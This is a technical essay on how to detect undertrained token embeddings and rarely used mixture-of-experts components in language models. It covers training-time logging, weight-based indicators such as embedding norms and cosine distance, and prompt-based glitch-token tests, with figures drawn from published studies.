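In a model with tied embeddings, each token has a single row for both input and output, so an unused token's row still gets an output gradient at every step and keeps a normal length. Liu and colleagues searched 291 repositories of public model weights for near-zero input rows belonging to reachable tokens. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones.

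The tied models still have the fault in another form. When a user types an unused token, the model receives a vector that training has only pushed away from correct answers, and that is nearly identical to the vectors of the other unused tokens. Lazić and colleagues found this pattern in the 99 tokens that Gemma 3 reserves for later use. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) attributes the general shift of the table to the output embeddings, so tying also carries that shift over to the input side.

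In untied models, a token can look undertrained in the input table but trained in the output table. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input rows and found that 92% had output rows longer than 0.3 times the median. An auditor who checked only output row lengths would have missed most of these tokens.

### Record every row and add some controls

The training software can track each token through the run with little overhead. It can record how often the token has occurred as input, how often it has been the correct answer, the last step at which it occurred, and the lengths of its input and output rows. The two counts can differ because a marker for the start of a text occurs only as input. For a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, these records take about 4 megabytes per checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights).

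Comparing checkpoints provides another test, which needs no counts. If a row received no gradient between two checkpoints, its direction is exactly the same in both and its length has changed only by the decay factor. Without decay, the two copies are identical. Anyone can run this test on a model with public checkpoints, even if the training data are secret. Rounding can make the result less clear when the developer stores weights at low precision.

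Output rows and tied rows move at every step, so they need a comparison group. Rana and colleagues added a small set of dummy tokens that never occurred in their training data, averaged their embeddings at the end, and looked for real tokens close to that average. Dummy tokens work as controls because their rows go through the same initialization, decay and drift as the rest of the table. Many models already have spare rows that can serve this purpose, because developers often round up the size of the table. Rounding GPT-2's 50,257 entries up to 50,304, for example, leaves 47 spare rows. These are usable as long as the software includes them when it computes probabilities. Reserved tokens such as "<mask>" are riskier because Land and Bartolo found that they had often appeared in training data, probably in code and guides about language models.

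Keeping each dummy token's value is better than keeping only the average, because with 50 dummies the auditor can see how much untrained rows vary and treat any real token within that range as suspect.

### When to stop a run

There is no standard threshold for stopping a run. The most useful warning is a large gap between the count the auditor predicted before training and the count so far. The log for a hypothetical untied model might look like this after 100,000 of its 500,000 steps.

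| Token | Expected so far | Counted | Input row, relative to its start | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dummies | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | None (controls) |
| Leftover fragment | 3 | 2 | 0.07 | Put on the suspect list |
| " quernstone" | 540 | 528 | 0.8 | None |
| Common Telugu word | 80,000 | 0 | 0.05 | Stop the run |

The fragment is a minor defect that the developer can deal with later. The absence of the Telugu word means that something is wrong with the data. A whole source may be missing, or the software may be using the wrong version of the tokenizer. The auditor could notice this after 25 steps rather than 100,000, because the word should have occurred about 20 times by then, and in well-shuffled text the chance of seeing none is about 2 in a billion.

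A second reason to stop is an infinite gradient norm, the combined size of all the gradients in a step. Liu and colleagues traced this failure in gated sequence models, which replace some or all of the usual attention layers with layers that carry a running summary of earlier text. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, and when the input is almost zero, rescaling multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000. In an ordinary transformer, the first attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the problem ends there. In many gated models, the current token's vector also controls how much of the summary gets through. A near-zero vector lets almost nothing through, so the next layer multiplies the gradient again.

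The gradient can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude this way. Training software normally limits large gradients by dividing all of them by their norm. If the norm overflows to infinity, every gradient in the batch becomes zero, and the software reports no error. Liu and colleagues saw this on about 20% of steps when they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu, because some Telugu tokens had near-zero rows. Handling the input embeddings separately when limiting gradients fixed the problem.

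A short pilot run works well for finding missing data or a wrong tokenizer, since both show up in the counts almost at once. It is less useful for seeing how the weights will end up. In the earlier example, an unused row still has 74% of its length after 10,000 steps, so the auditor has to compare it with the dummies instead of looking for rows near zero.

Some effects appear only later in training. Nakatsuka and Kubo measured how much of the signal entering OLMo 2's second layer came directly from the token's embedding. The share was about zero at 10,000 steps, 18% at 40,000 and 92% at 100,000. A bad embedding might therefore do little harm in a short pilot run and more in the finished model, though they didn't test undertrained tokens specifically.

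### Experts that the router seldom picks

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a scoring layer called the router picks a few of them for each token. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) describes a feedback loop that can result, in which experts with an early lead attract more tokens and improve faster, and the rest may end up permanently "dead". If no token in a batch reaches an expert, weight decay shrinks its weights, just as it shrinks an unused embedding.

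Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form as

n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. For four equally used experts the penalty is 1. If one expert has 70% of both quantities and the others have 10% each, it rises to 2.08. Another method, from DeepSeek, leaves the loss alone and adjusts the router's scores directly, raising them for underused experts.

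Neither the penalty nor the score adjustment guarantees that experts are used evenly. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compared four combinations of the two at five model sizes. A weak penalty with no score adjustment gave more uneven loads overall, but adjusting the scores made loads drastically more uneven as the number of experts grew. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tracked loads during training on repeated data. In small models, the loads looked unusual only when the data repeated more than 128 times. In models with a billion parameters, the loads rose and fell partly in time with the repeats.

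These measurements can miss an expert that receives no tokens, which is a serious gap for an audit. *Slicing and Dicing* divides the load of the busiest expert by the mean load, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* divides it by the median. Suppose a layer has eight experts and a batch sends them 160, 100, 100, 100, 100, 80, 80 and 80 tokens. Both ratios are 1.6. They are also 1.6 for loads of 160, 130, 110, 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0, although one expert gets nothing. MaxVio, which *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) uses, is the first ratio minus one, so it has the same gap. The log should therefore include every expert's running token total and the last step at which it received a token.

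*φ-Balancing* also measures the share of each subject's tokens that goes to each expert. This is worth recording too, because an expert with few tokens overall may handle most of the Telugu text, in which case its low total means the model has had little training for Telugu users.

However, a low token total doesn't prove that an expert is undertrained. If a model picks 8 of 128 experts for each token and trains on two trillion tokens, the average expert receives 125 billion. An expert with 1% of that load still receives 1.25 billion, far more than any rare token's embedding gets. Loads measured after training are even harder to interpret. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) reports imbalance factors above 10 at the high end for DeepSeek-MoE-16B-chat in use (1 would be perfectly even), but an expert may be idle simply because the text isn't about its subject.

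There is little evidence that uneven loads harm the finished model. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes a test in which two tiny experts classified handwritten digits. Accuracy fell as the load became more uneven, and a balancing penalty prevented the drop. But the drop occurred only when the experts were tiny. When one expert was large enough to do the whole task, losing the other hardly affected accuracy.

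### Experts joined later, and image connectors

Some developers train experts separately on subjects such as code or law, then join them and train a new router. Each expert has had plenty of data, but only on one subject, so the auditor should count how many tokens of each subject reach each expert after the join, including tokens from text that mixes subjects. The auditor should also check the embeddings. If the developer averages four copies of the embedding table and a token occurred in the data for only one of them, the average keeps only a quarter of what that copy learned.

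A model that accepts images usually has a connector, a small network that converts the output of a separately trained image encoder into vectors the language model can read. Every image passes through the whole connector, but some weights can still be undertrained because the gradient for each first-layer weight is proportional to the encoder feature it multiplies. If a feature is almost always near zero in the connector's training images but large in, say, scanned forms, the weights for that feature will have learned little. An auditor can compare each feature's typical size on the training images with its typical size on the images users send. These suggestions for joined experts and connectors follow from how gradients work, but much less measurement supports them than supports the findings on embeddings.

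### Can a layer's spectrum show undertraining?

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a way to judge how well a layer is trained from its weights alone. Their method computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and fits a power law to the largest ones. The eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. They associate power-law exponents between about 2 and 6 with well-trained layers and treat higher exponents as a sign of undertraining.

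Their main evidence is that, within families of related models, the exponents tend to track the models' reported accuracy. This is evidence about the quality of whole models, but it doesn't show whether a high exponent means that little data reached a particular layer. Land and Bartolo, by contrast, tested their indicators against token counts.

The method is also unsuited to finding undertrained tokens. If 500 rows in a table of 100,000 have shrunk to zero, they add nothing to WᵀW. Its eigenvalues are the same as if those rows had been removed, so the exponent would barely change.

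Spectral analysis has a better chance of detecting undertraining in experts. Weight decay shrinks all the weights of an unused expert by the same factor, so the expert's spectrum keeps the shape it had at random initialisation, which is recognisably different from that of a trained matrix. A developer who has logged how many tokens each expert received could easily check whether the spectral exponents vary with those totals.

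## Finding undertrained embeddings in finished weights

Many auditors have a model's weights but not its training data, so they can't count how often each token occurred. They can still rank tokens by how undertrained they appear, because training leaves the embedding rows of unused tokens shrunken, unchanged or pointing in a common direction. Researchers call the number used for this ranking an indicator. An indicator cuts a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens to a list short enough to test with prompts, but it doesn't prove that a token misbehaves.

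### Load the tables and find some unused rows

The auditor needs only the tokenizer and the embedding tables. Zhang and colleagues read 4.9 GB of tables from the published files of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash without downloading the rest of the model.

The auditor should first check whether the input and output tables are tied, which can vary within a model family. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more don't (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*).

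Next, the auditor collects rows that were almost certainly never trained. Good candidates are the rows for padding, reserved tokens, the thirteen bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8, and any dummy tokens the developer added, such as the three unused tokens in each model trained for *From Where Words Come*. Zhang and colleagues compared the lengths of input rows for unused and ordinary tokens in four models.

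| Model | Unused rows | Their median length | Median length for ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 padding rows | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 padding rows | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 padding rows | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 reserved tokens | 0 | 0.81 |

No single length cut-off would work for all four. A row of length 0.2 looks untrained in the Qwen models, but in MiniMax's it is ten times as long as an unused row.

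MiniCPM5-2B also shows why one kind of reference row isn't enough. Its reserved tokens have input rows of exactly zero and share one output row, so the developer probably overwrote those rows. Its thirteen impossible bytes have input rows with lengths between 0.03 and 0.33. An auditor who looked only for rows as short as the reserved ones would miss all thirteen.

Finally, the auditor sets aside unreachable tokens and those containing only part of a character, since neither can go into an ordinary prompt. This changes how many models count as affected. Liu and colleagues found 67 models with near-zero input rows for reachable tokens, and another 25 in which the only such rows belonged to padding or unreachable entries. The reachable tokens with near-zero rows included pieces of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script, and bits of code ending in a carriage return.

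### Two indicators

Land and Bartolo proposed the two indicators that most later work uses. The first is the norm, or length, of a token's input embedding. If token i has the input row eᵢ with d entries, its norm is

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢd²).

The second compares directions in the output table. Let R be the set of known unused tokens and oᵢ the output row of token i. The auditor averages the unused rows,

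u = (1/|R|) Σ oᵣ, summing over every r in R,

and computes each token's cosine distance from that average:

Cᵢ = 1 − (oᵢ · u) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 if the row points the same way as the unused average, 1 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For both indicators, a low value means the token looks undertrained.

This example uses three dimensions, although real rows have thousands. Suppose an untied model has two unused tokens with output rows (−1, 2, 3) and (−1, 2, 1). Their average is u = (−1, 2, 2), which has length 3. The example also includes the server name and the rare word from the earlier coverage count, along with a common word and a start-of-text marker.

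| Token | Input row | Norm | Output row | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " water" | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | (2, 2, −1) | 1.00 |
| " quernstone" | (0.4, −0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 | (1, 2, 2) | 0.22 |
| "srvlogQX" | (0.01, 0.02, −0.02) | 0.03 | (−2, 4, 5) | 0.006 |
| Start-of-text marker | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (−2, 3, 4) | 0.010 |

For " quernstone", the output row has length 3 and its product with u is −1 + 4 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 1 − 7/9 = 0.22. "srvlogQX" ranks lowest on both indicators. The indicators disagree about the start-of-text marker, which appears constantly in the model's input but never has to be predicted. Its input row is therefore well trained, while its output row has drifted with those of the unused tokens.

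Land and Bartolo recommend the input norm for untied models, partly because it needs no reference rows. For tied models they use the cosine distance, and the toy example shows why. If the output rows were the model's only table, the unused "srvlogQX" would have the longest row of the four, at 6.7, and ranking by length would put it last on the list of suspects.

Lopardo and colleagues provide evidence that a tied table should be interpreted as an output table. They found the best linear map between the tables of a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, then compared the rows. The tied rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output rows and 0.53 with its input rows. The two versions also had somewhat different training data, but GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) showed the same pattern.

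### Checking the indicators against real counts

Few developers publish how often each token appears in their training data, so the best validation of Land and Bartolo's indicators comes from one model, OLMo v1.7 7B. The indicators closely tracked that model's token counts.

They also checked the indicators against behaviour. They ran their prompt test on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, and 191 failed. When they tested only the 993 tokens with the shortest input rows, about 2% of the total, 175 failed. So the shortcut found

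175 / 191 ≈ 92%

of the failures and saved

1 − 993 / 49,575 ≈ 98%

of the tests. Among the shortest rows, 18% of tokens failed. Among the other 48,582, only 16 did, or about 1 in 3,000.

The paper's main table lists 178 confirmed tokens for this model rather than 175. It probably uses a different indicator, since the output-based ones found between 177 and 179. One of these, the straight-line distance from the unused average, is sensitive to vector length. In the toy example it would wrongly rank " quernstone", at a distance of 2.0, as more suspect than "srvlogQX", at 3.7, but in OLMo it found the most failures, 179.

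Land and Bartolo also tried subtracting the average row from every row in the table before measuring angles, because in some models all the rows point in similar directions. Subtracting it led to more confirmed tokens in Gemma 2B (3,310 against 3,161) but fewer in Mistral 7B (54 against 63), so the plain version is good enough to start with.

The 92% is a share of the tokens that fail one strict prompt test, and it comes from one model whose developers applied weight decay to every input row. Mistral 7B also has untied embeddings, but its input norm led to only 53 confirmed tokens, ten fewer than the cosine distance did. Computing both indicators takes seconds, so an auditor may as well test every token that either ranks near the bottom.

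The 2% cut-off can also be much too low. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens that Land and Bartolo tested failed, so there were almost certainly many more just above the cut-off. In Jamba, only 6 of 1,280 failed. It makes more sense to work up the ranking in batches and stop when failures become rare. A histogram helps to choose where to start, because in most models the undertrained tokens form a separate peak near zero. The gap is large in OLMoE, where the unused rows are almost exactly zero and Liu and colleagues found that every token in their sample of the training data had an input row between 0.11 and 0.60 long.

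### When short rows are not undertrained

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) compares input norms with Wikipedia word counts in thirteen models. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if longer rows always belong to more frequent tokens and 0 if there is no relationship.

| Model | Embeddings | Rank correlation of norm with frequency |
|---|---|---|
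| Pythia, six sizes | Untied | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Kimi K3 | Untied | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Untied | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | Untied | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untied | −0.29 |
| Gemma-4 | Tied | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tied | −0.08 |
| GPT-2 | Tied | −0.46 |

The results mostly support using the norm for untied models and avoiding it for tied ones. In Gemma-4, every row has the same length by design, so the norm cannot distinguish undertrained rows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception, because it is untied but its shortest rows belong to frequent tokens. Token counts from the Wikipedia text are a weak stand-in for real training data, since the text contained only 44% of this model's vocabulary, but a low norm in this model still needs support from the other indicator.

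Even where the correlation is positive, most short rows have had some training. Pythia's initial weights are public, so Quemy could compare the directions of the shortest tenth of rows in two of the smaller models before and after training. The cosine similarity was 0.02, the same as for the other rows, whereas untrained rows would have a similarity of 1. In Pythia-6.9B, all 36 tokens that had failed Land and Bartolo's prompt test were in the shortest tenth, but that tenth contains about 5,000 tokens. Low norms are therefore useful for choosing which tokens to test, but they don't justify deleting a token on their own.

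The most frequent tokens can have shorter rows than moderately frequent ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical norm in Qwen3.5-9B peaks at 0.96, for tokens that each make up about 1 in 180,000 of the text, and falls to 0.79 for those that each make up about 1 in 560. When they estimated the frequencies of byte tokens from their norms, the estimates for this model and MiniCPM5-2B were more than fifty times too low. Untrained rows can still be detected because they are far shorter, but an auditor can't convert a norm into a count without checking how norm varies with frequency in that model.

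The norm is also uninformative early in training. After 20 billion tokens, nearly all the input rows of the untied OLMo-1B had norms between 0.8 and 1.0, and Lopardo and colleagues concluded that the rows had barely moved from their starting values.

### gpt-oss: unrecognised tokens with long rows

In the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss, about 936 input rows have norms close to 2. As the usual rule predicts, they belong to reserved tokens, the bytes from 0xF5 to 0xFF, and a few other odd byte sequences. But the rule can't explain why the longest rows include common words such as " accordingly" (norm 247) and " code" (244).

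But rows nearly as long belong to Chinese spam for lotteries and adult websites, and to fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. One token from a lottery advertisement has a norm of 208. When asked to translate the 50 or so Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name their language, the larger gpt-oss model failed all four attempts on about half of them and succeeded in all four on only about a fifth. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, answered correctly throughout, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate.

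The model probably saw these tokens more than a few times. Rows in gpt-oss have 2,880 entries, so a norm of 208 means a typical entry of about 3.9. With Adam's usual settings and a learning rate of 0.0003, one isolated occurrence can move an entry by at most about 0.002. Reaching 3.9 would take at least 2,000 occurrences, all moving the entry in the same direction. OpenAI hasn't published its learning rate, and a much higher one for embeddings would mean far fewer occurrences were needed.

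A likelier explanation is that the tokens occurred often, but in repetitive text. Spam repeats the same phrases next to each other, which could change a token's embedding a lot without teaching the model what the phrase means. Lists of banned phrases would have the same effect, and some of these strings appear in such lists on the code-sharing site GitHub. The models were more likely to recognise tokens that had more search results on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45), although a string that is common there is probably common elsewhere too. If so, the tokens are still undertrained despite their many updates, because few of those updates were useful.

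GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, also shows signs of partial learning. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word meaning "people". It seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it.

Another suggestion is that the last stage of training concentrated on code and reasoning, so the rows for words such as " code" kept growing while all the others decayed slightly. That could explain the longest English rows but not the spam rows, which should have become shorter because spam would rarely have appeared in that stage.

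It's also unclear whether weight decay shortened the unused rows. The published weights contain separate input and output tables, so it could have, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it applied decay to the embeddings. A norm of 2 corresponds to a typical entry of 0.037, not far from the 0.020 at which OLMo 2's embeddings start, so the 936 rows may never have shrunk and may only look short because the others grew.

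*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of GPT-2's longest output vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, and that the model tends to give such tokens low probabilities. This is only a partial parallel, because GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so the output side can lengthen its rows directly, whereas in gpt-oss it can't affect the input rows that way.

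The test on gpt-oss covered only the longest Chinese rows, with no medium-length rows for comparison. It shows that a long row doesn't guarantee a well-learned token, but not that long rows are worse than average. To check whether they are, an auditor could ask the model the same questions about a random sample of Chinese tokens. To see whether length itself causes the failures, the auditor could shorten a row without changing its direction and ask again.

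### A prompt is only as strong as its shortest row

Norms may also help to identify fragile prompts. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) changed how the tokenizer of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct cut up text, without retraining the model, and measured the effect on German-to-English translation. They called a sentence robust if a large change in its tokens made little difference to the translation, and sensitive if a small change made a large difference. For each sequence of tokens L, they then found the smallest norm of any token in it:

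min ‖E(t)‖ over all t in L.

| Change to the tokenizer | Sensitive sentences | Their minimum norm | Robust sentences | Their minimum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete merges at random | 157 | 1,610 | 420 | 2,891 |
| Split into single characters | 115 | 1,607 | 430 | 2,891 |
| Shuffle the order of merges | 128 | 1,540 | 415 | 2,838 |
| Take the longest match from the left | 64 | 1,627 | 406 | 2,748 |
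| Use as few tokens as possible | 60 | 1,598 | 397 | 2,720 |

The minimum was 41% to 46% lower for sensitive sentences under all five changes. Sawada and Goyal consider this consistent with undertrained tokens causing the sensitivity, since one bad token can ruin a whole answer.

The evidence is only a correlation, and sentences with rare tokens may be harder to translate for other reasons, such as technical vocabulary. The paper also doesn't explain why its norms are in the thousands, when a typical row in the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues measured has a norm of about 1. The pattern is still useful for choosing which real prompts to test first, because the auditor can look up every token's norm without running the model.

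### Which indicator to use

Where to start depends on whether the tables are tied and how the developer applied weight decay. If the documentation doesn't cover decay, the unused rows often show whether it was applied to them, because near-zero lengths suggest that it was.

| Architecture | Indicator to start with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, decay on every input row (OLMo v1.7, OLMoE) | Input norm, looking for a group near zero | Doesn't flag tokens the model reads but never learned to write |
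| Untied, decay only on rows in use (Pythia, GPT-NeoX) | Input norm, compared with unused rows | Most short rows have had some training |
| Untied, no decay on embeddings (OLMo v1) | Cosine distance in the output table | Flags start-of-text markers and other input-only tokens |
| Untied, decay unknown (gpt-oss) | Both indicators, plus a sample of the longest rows | Poorly learned tokens can have long input rows |
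| Tied (GPT-2, Command R) | Cosine distance from unused rows | Depends on finding reserved rows that the developer neither trained nor overwrote |
| Tied, with all rows the same length (Gemma-4) | Cosine distance from unused rows | The norm is useless even as a cross-check |

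## Testing whether suspect tokens cause failures

After ranking a vocabulary's tokens by how undertrained they look, an auditor still has to test which ones the model mishandles. Researchers do this with prompts, but the number of bad tokens they find depends heavily on what they ask and which answers they accept as correct. This is how one paper can report 556 bad tokens in a version of Llama 3 while another reports 22,026 in a closely related version.

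### Make copying as easy as possible

Land and Bartolo use three prompts that should make almost any token easy to repeat. The first is a description of a device that copies its input exactly, followed by nineteen examples of it copying the suspect token and then the token once more. The second is a question about what the token means, preceded by an example in which an assistant starts its answer by quoting an unknown word. The third is the token repeated many times.

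The model writes three tokens in response to each prompt, and the auditor records the probability it gave the suspect at each position. The token fails if the highest of these nine probabilities is below 1%:

max P(t) < 0.01.

Suppose a token's highest probability is 0.002 on one prompt, 0.0004 on another and 0.03 on the last. The token passes, even though the model would almost never write it. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that a token is fine, although failing is strong evidence of a fault. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass but still cause wrong behaviour.

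The test also produces false alarms. Jamba's start-of-text marker was clearly well trained, judging by its weights, but its highest probability was about 1 in 100 million because the model never has to write it. A model that strongly favours English may translate a foreign token instead of repeating it. Models also often drop a token's leading space, which produces a different token, so Land and Bartolo vary the spacing and quotation marks between prompts.

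### Add spelling and counting

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, the set of repetition, spelling and length tasks used to produce the GlitchPatch counts. In a length task, for example, the correct answer for "fortawesome" is 11 characters.

In the GlitchPatch version, the model gets one attempt at each task, with no examples. In the repetition task, its output must match the original byte for byte. Tang and colleagues ran all three tasks on every vocabulary entry, including tokens that contain only part of a character. If such a token has no readable text, the test oddly requires the model to list and count the token's bytes.

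### Search for tokens that make the model uncertain

Running three tasks on Llama 3.1's 128,256 entries takes nearly 385,000 prompts. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, try to find the bad tokens with far fewer, by looking for those that leave the model most uncertain. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the start of the reply, so the next token should be the one in question. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction,

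H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39.

The search avoids computing this for every token:

1. Start at one token c, usually the one with the shortest embedding, and compute its entropy and how that entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly (the gradient).
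2. Find the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, and estimate the entropy of each as H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c), where eₜ and e_c are the two embeddings.
3. Test the eight tokens with the highest estimates on three repetition prompts. A token fails if it is not the model's top choice on any of them.
4. Move to whichever of the eight has the highest actual entropy, and repeat with the tokens not yet tested.

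The estimate is reliable only for nearby embeddings, and the search found far fewer bad tokens when Wu and colleagues let it cover the whole vocabulary. They compared the search on ten models with Land and Bartolo's method, which they describe as ranking tokens by embedding norm.

| Model | Failures in first 2,000 tested, Land and Bartolo's ranking | Failures in first 2,000 tested, GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|
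| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1,842 | 1,847 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 984 | 1,019 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 496 | 516 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct | 489 | 517 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 130 | 302 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 918 | 976 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more failures on average than the simple ranking, but about four fifths of the gain came from the two Llama models and Mistral-7B. Among the first 1,000 tokens each method tested in Llama 3.1, the ranking found 664 failures and GlitchMiner found 568. An auditor with little computing time can reasonably start with the ranking, then use GlitchMiner to look for failures it missed. In both Qwen models, more than 90% of the tested tokens failed, so neither method came close to finding all the failures.

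A search based on entropy may also miss some failing tokens. If a model always turns one string into the same unrelated word, its entropy is low even though the output is wrong. Wu and colleagues found higher average entropy for failing tokens in all ten models, but individual failing tokens could still have low entropy.

### Why the counts differ fortyfold

Comparing the results for the two Llama versions shows where they begin to differ. The top row is for Llama 3 8B, and the other rows are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

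| What counts as a failure | Tokens tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on all three easy prompts | 2,540 top suspects | 556 (22%) |
| Not the top choice on any of three prompts | 2,000 top suspects | 935 (47%) |
| Not the top choice on any of three prompts | 2,000 chosen by GlitchMiner | 1,164 (58%) |
| Inexact repetition in a single attempt | All 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) |
| Wrong repetition or spelling | All 128,256 | 16,579 (12.9%) |
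| Wrong repetition, spelling or length | All 128,256 | 22,026 (17.2%) |

The last three rows come from Tang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis. Removing the spelling and length tasks lowers the count by 10,293, a little under half of the gap, to 11,733. That is still 21 times 556, so poor spelling and counting can't be the whole explanation.

Most of what remains probably comes from how strictly repetition is judged. A token that the model would write 30% of the time easily passes Land and Bartolo's test, but is likely to fail when the model gets one attempt and must copy it exactly. Without examples showing that it should copy literally, a chat model may also complete a fragment, as ChatGPT did with "bsite". The effect of the stricter standard is clearest among the top suspects, whose failure rate roughly doubles when a token has to be the model's top choice. That comparison is imperfect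 because the prompts and the model version also changed.

Testing more tokens matters mainly when the looser standard is also used, because few other tokens in OLMo's vocabulary failed the strict test. The entries that Land and Bartolo left out also explain little. Their 2,540 suspects were 2% of the eligible tokens, so about 127,000 tokens were eligible and only about 1,300 were left out.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) used a repetition task on seven models and found 7,895 failures among 182,517 tokens, or 4.3%.

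The choice of tasks makes a similar difference in all ten models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026.

| Model | Failed any task | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 19.50% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.42% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.17% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.80% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.20% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.75% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.20% | 7.9% |
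| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.50% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.38% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86% | 6.8% |

The strict count is a better estimate of how many tokens are severely undertrained. The broad count measures how often a model makes some mistake with a token's text. That matters to a developer whose product copies serial numbers, but it is much weaker evidence about training. An audit report should accompany any percentage with the prompts, the pass mark and the set of tokens tested.

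### Does miscounting letters show undertraining?

Tokens that fail only the length task make up 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens in these models. Tang and colleagues defend the task by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so the failures seem to come from particular tokens rather than a general inability to count. But some tokens, such as long words, are harder to count.

A model's input also doesn't include the letters inside a token. *The "spelling miracle"*, a post about GPT-3's spelling, discusses research suggesting that models learn more about letters when the tokenizer splits related text in varied ways. If a common word almost always appears as the same single token, training may teach the model exactly what the word means but provide little evidence of how to spell it.

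Tang and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether letter-counting failures come mostly from rare tokens. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B share a tokenizer, as do the two Gemma 4 models, so a token rare in one model's training is probably rare in the other's. If rarity caused most letter-counting failures, they should fall about as much as repetition failures do when the model gets bigger.

| Failure | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Change | Gemma E4B | Gemma 31B | Change |
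|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

Length failures fall by more than half from the smaller to the larger model in both families, while repetition failures barely change. Land and Bartolo's strict count changed about as little as the repetition failures, from 556 in Llama 3 8B to 462 in the 70B version. The drop in length failures suggests that miscounting depends largely on the model's general ability, so miscounting alone is poor evidence of undertraining. I think the same is true of misspelling, but I'm less sure.

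The failing tokens are much rarer than ordinary words, though. Across four benchmarks and ten models, only 595 of 31,640 questions (1.9%) contained any. If a question averages 100 tokens, a typical model's 26,500 or so failing tokens together make up about 1 in 5,300 tokens of benchmark text. Each failing token then appears on average once per 140 million tokens, or at that rate about 70,000 times in a training run of ten trillion tokens.

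This estimate is crude, and many tokens occur far less often than the average. Foreign-language tokens may also be more common in training data than in these benchmarks, which are mostly English and code. But the estimate is consistent with most of these tokens being rare and only some being badly undertrained. Running GlitchQuiz on OLMo, whose token counts are available, would be a much better test.

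### Check whether the failures matter in use

Few users ask a model to count the characters in "fortawesome". Tang and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models and tried them in three more realistic tasks:

- **Entity questions.** The model answered a question about something whose name contained the token, and another model judged whether the answer was relevant. Accuracy was 43.7%.
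- **Verbatim copying.** The model copied a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens that included the glitch token. Accuracy was 39.5%.
- **Code identifiers.** The model completed a function that used the string as a variable or function name. Accuracy was 52.6%.

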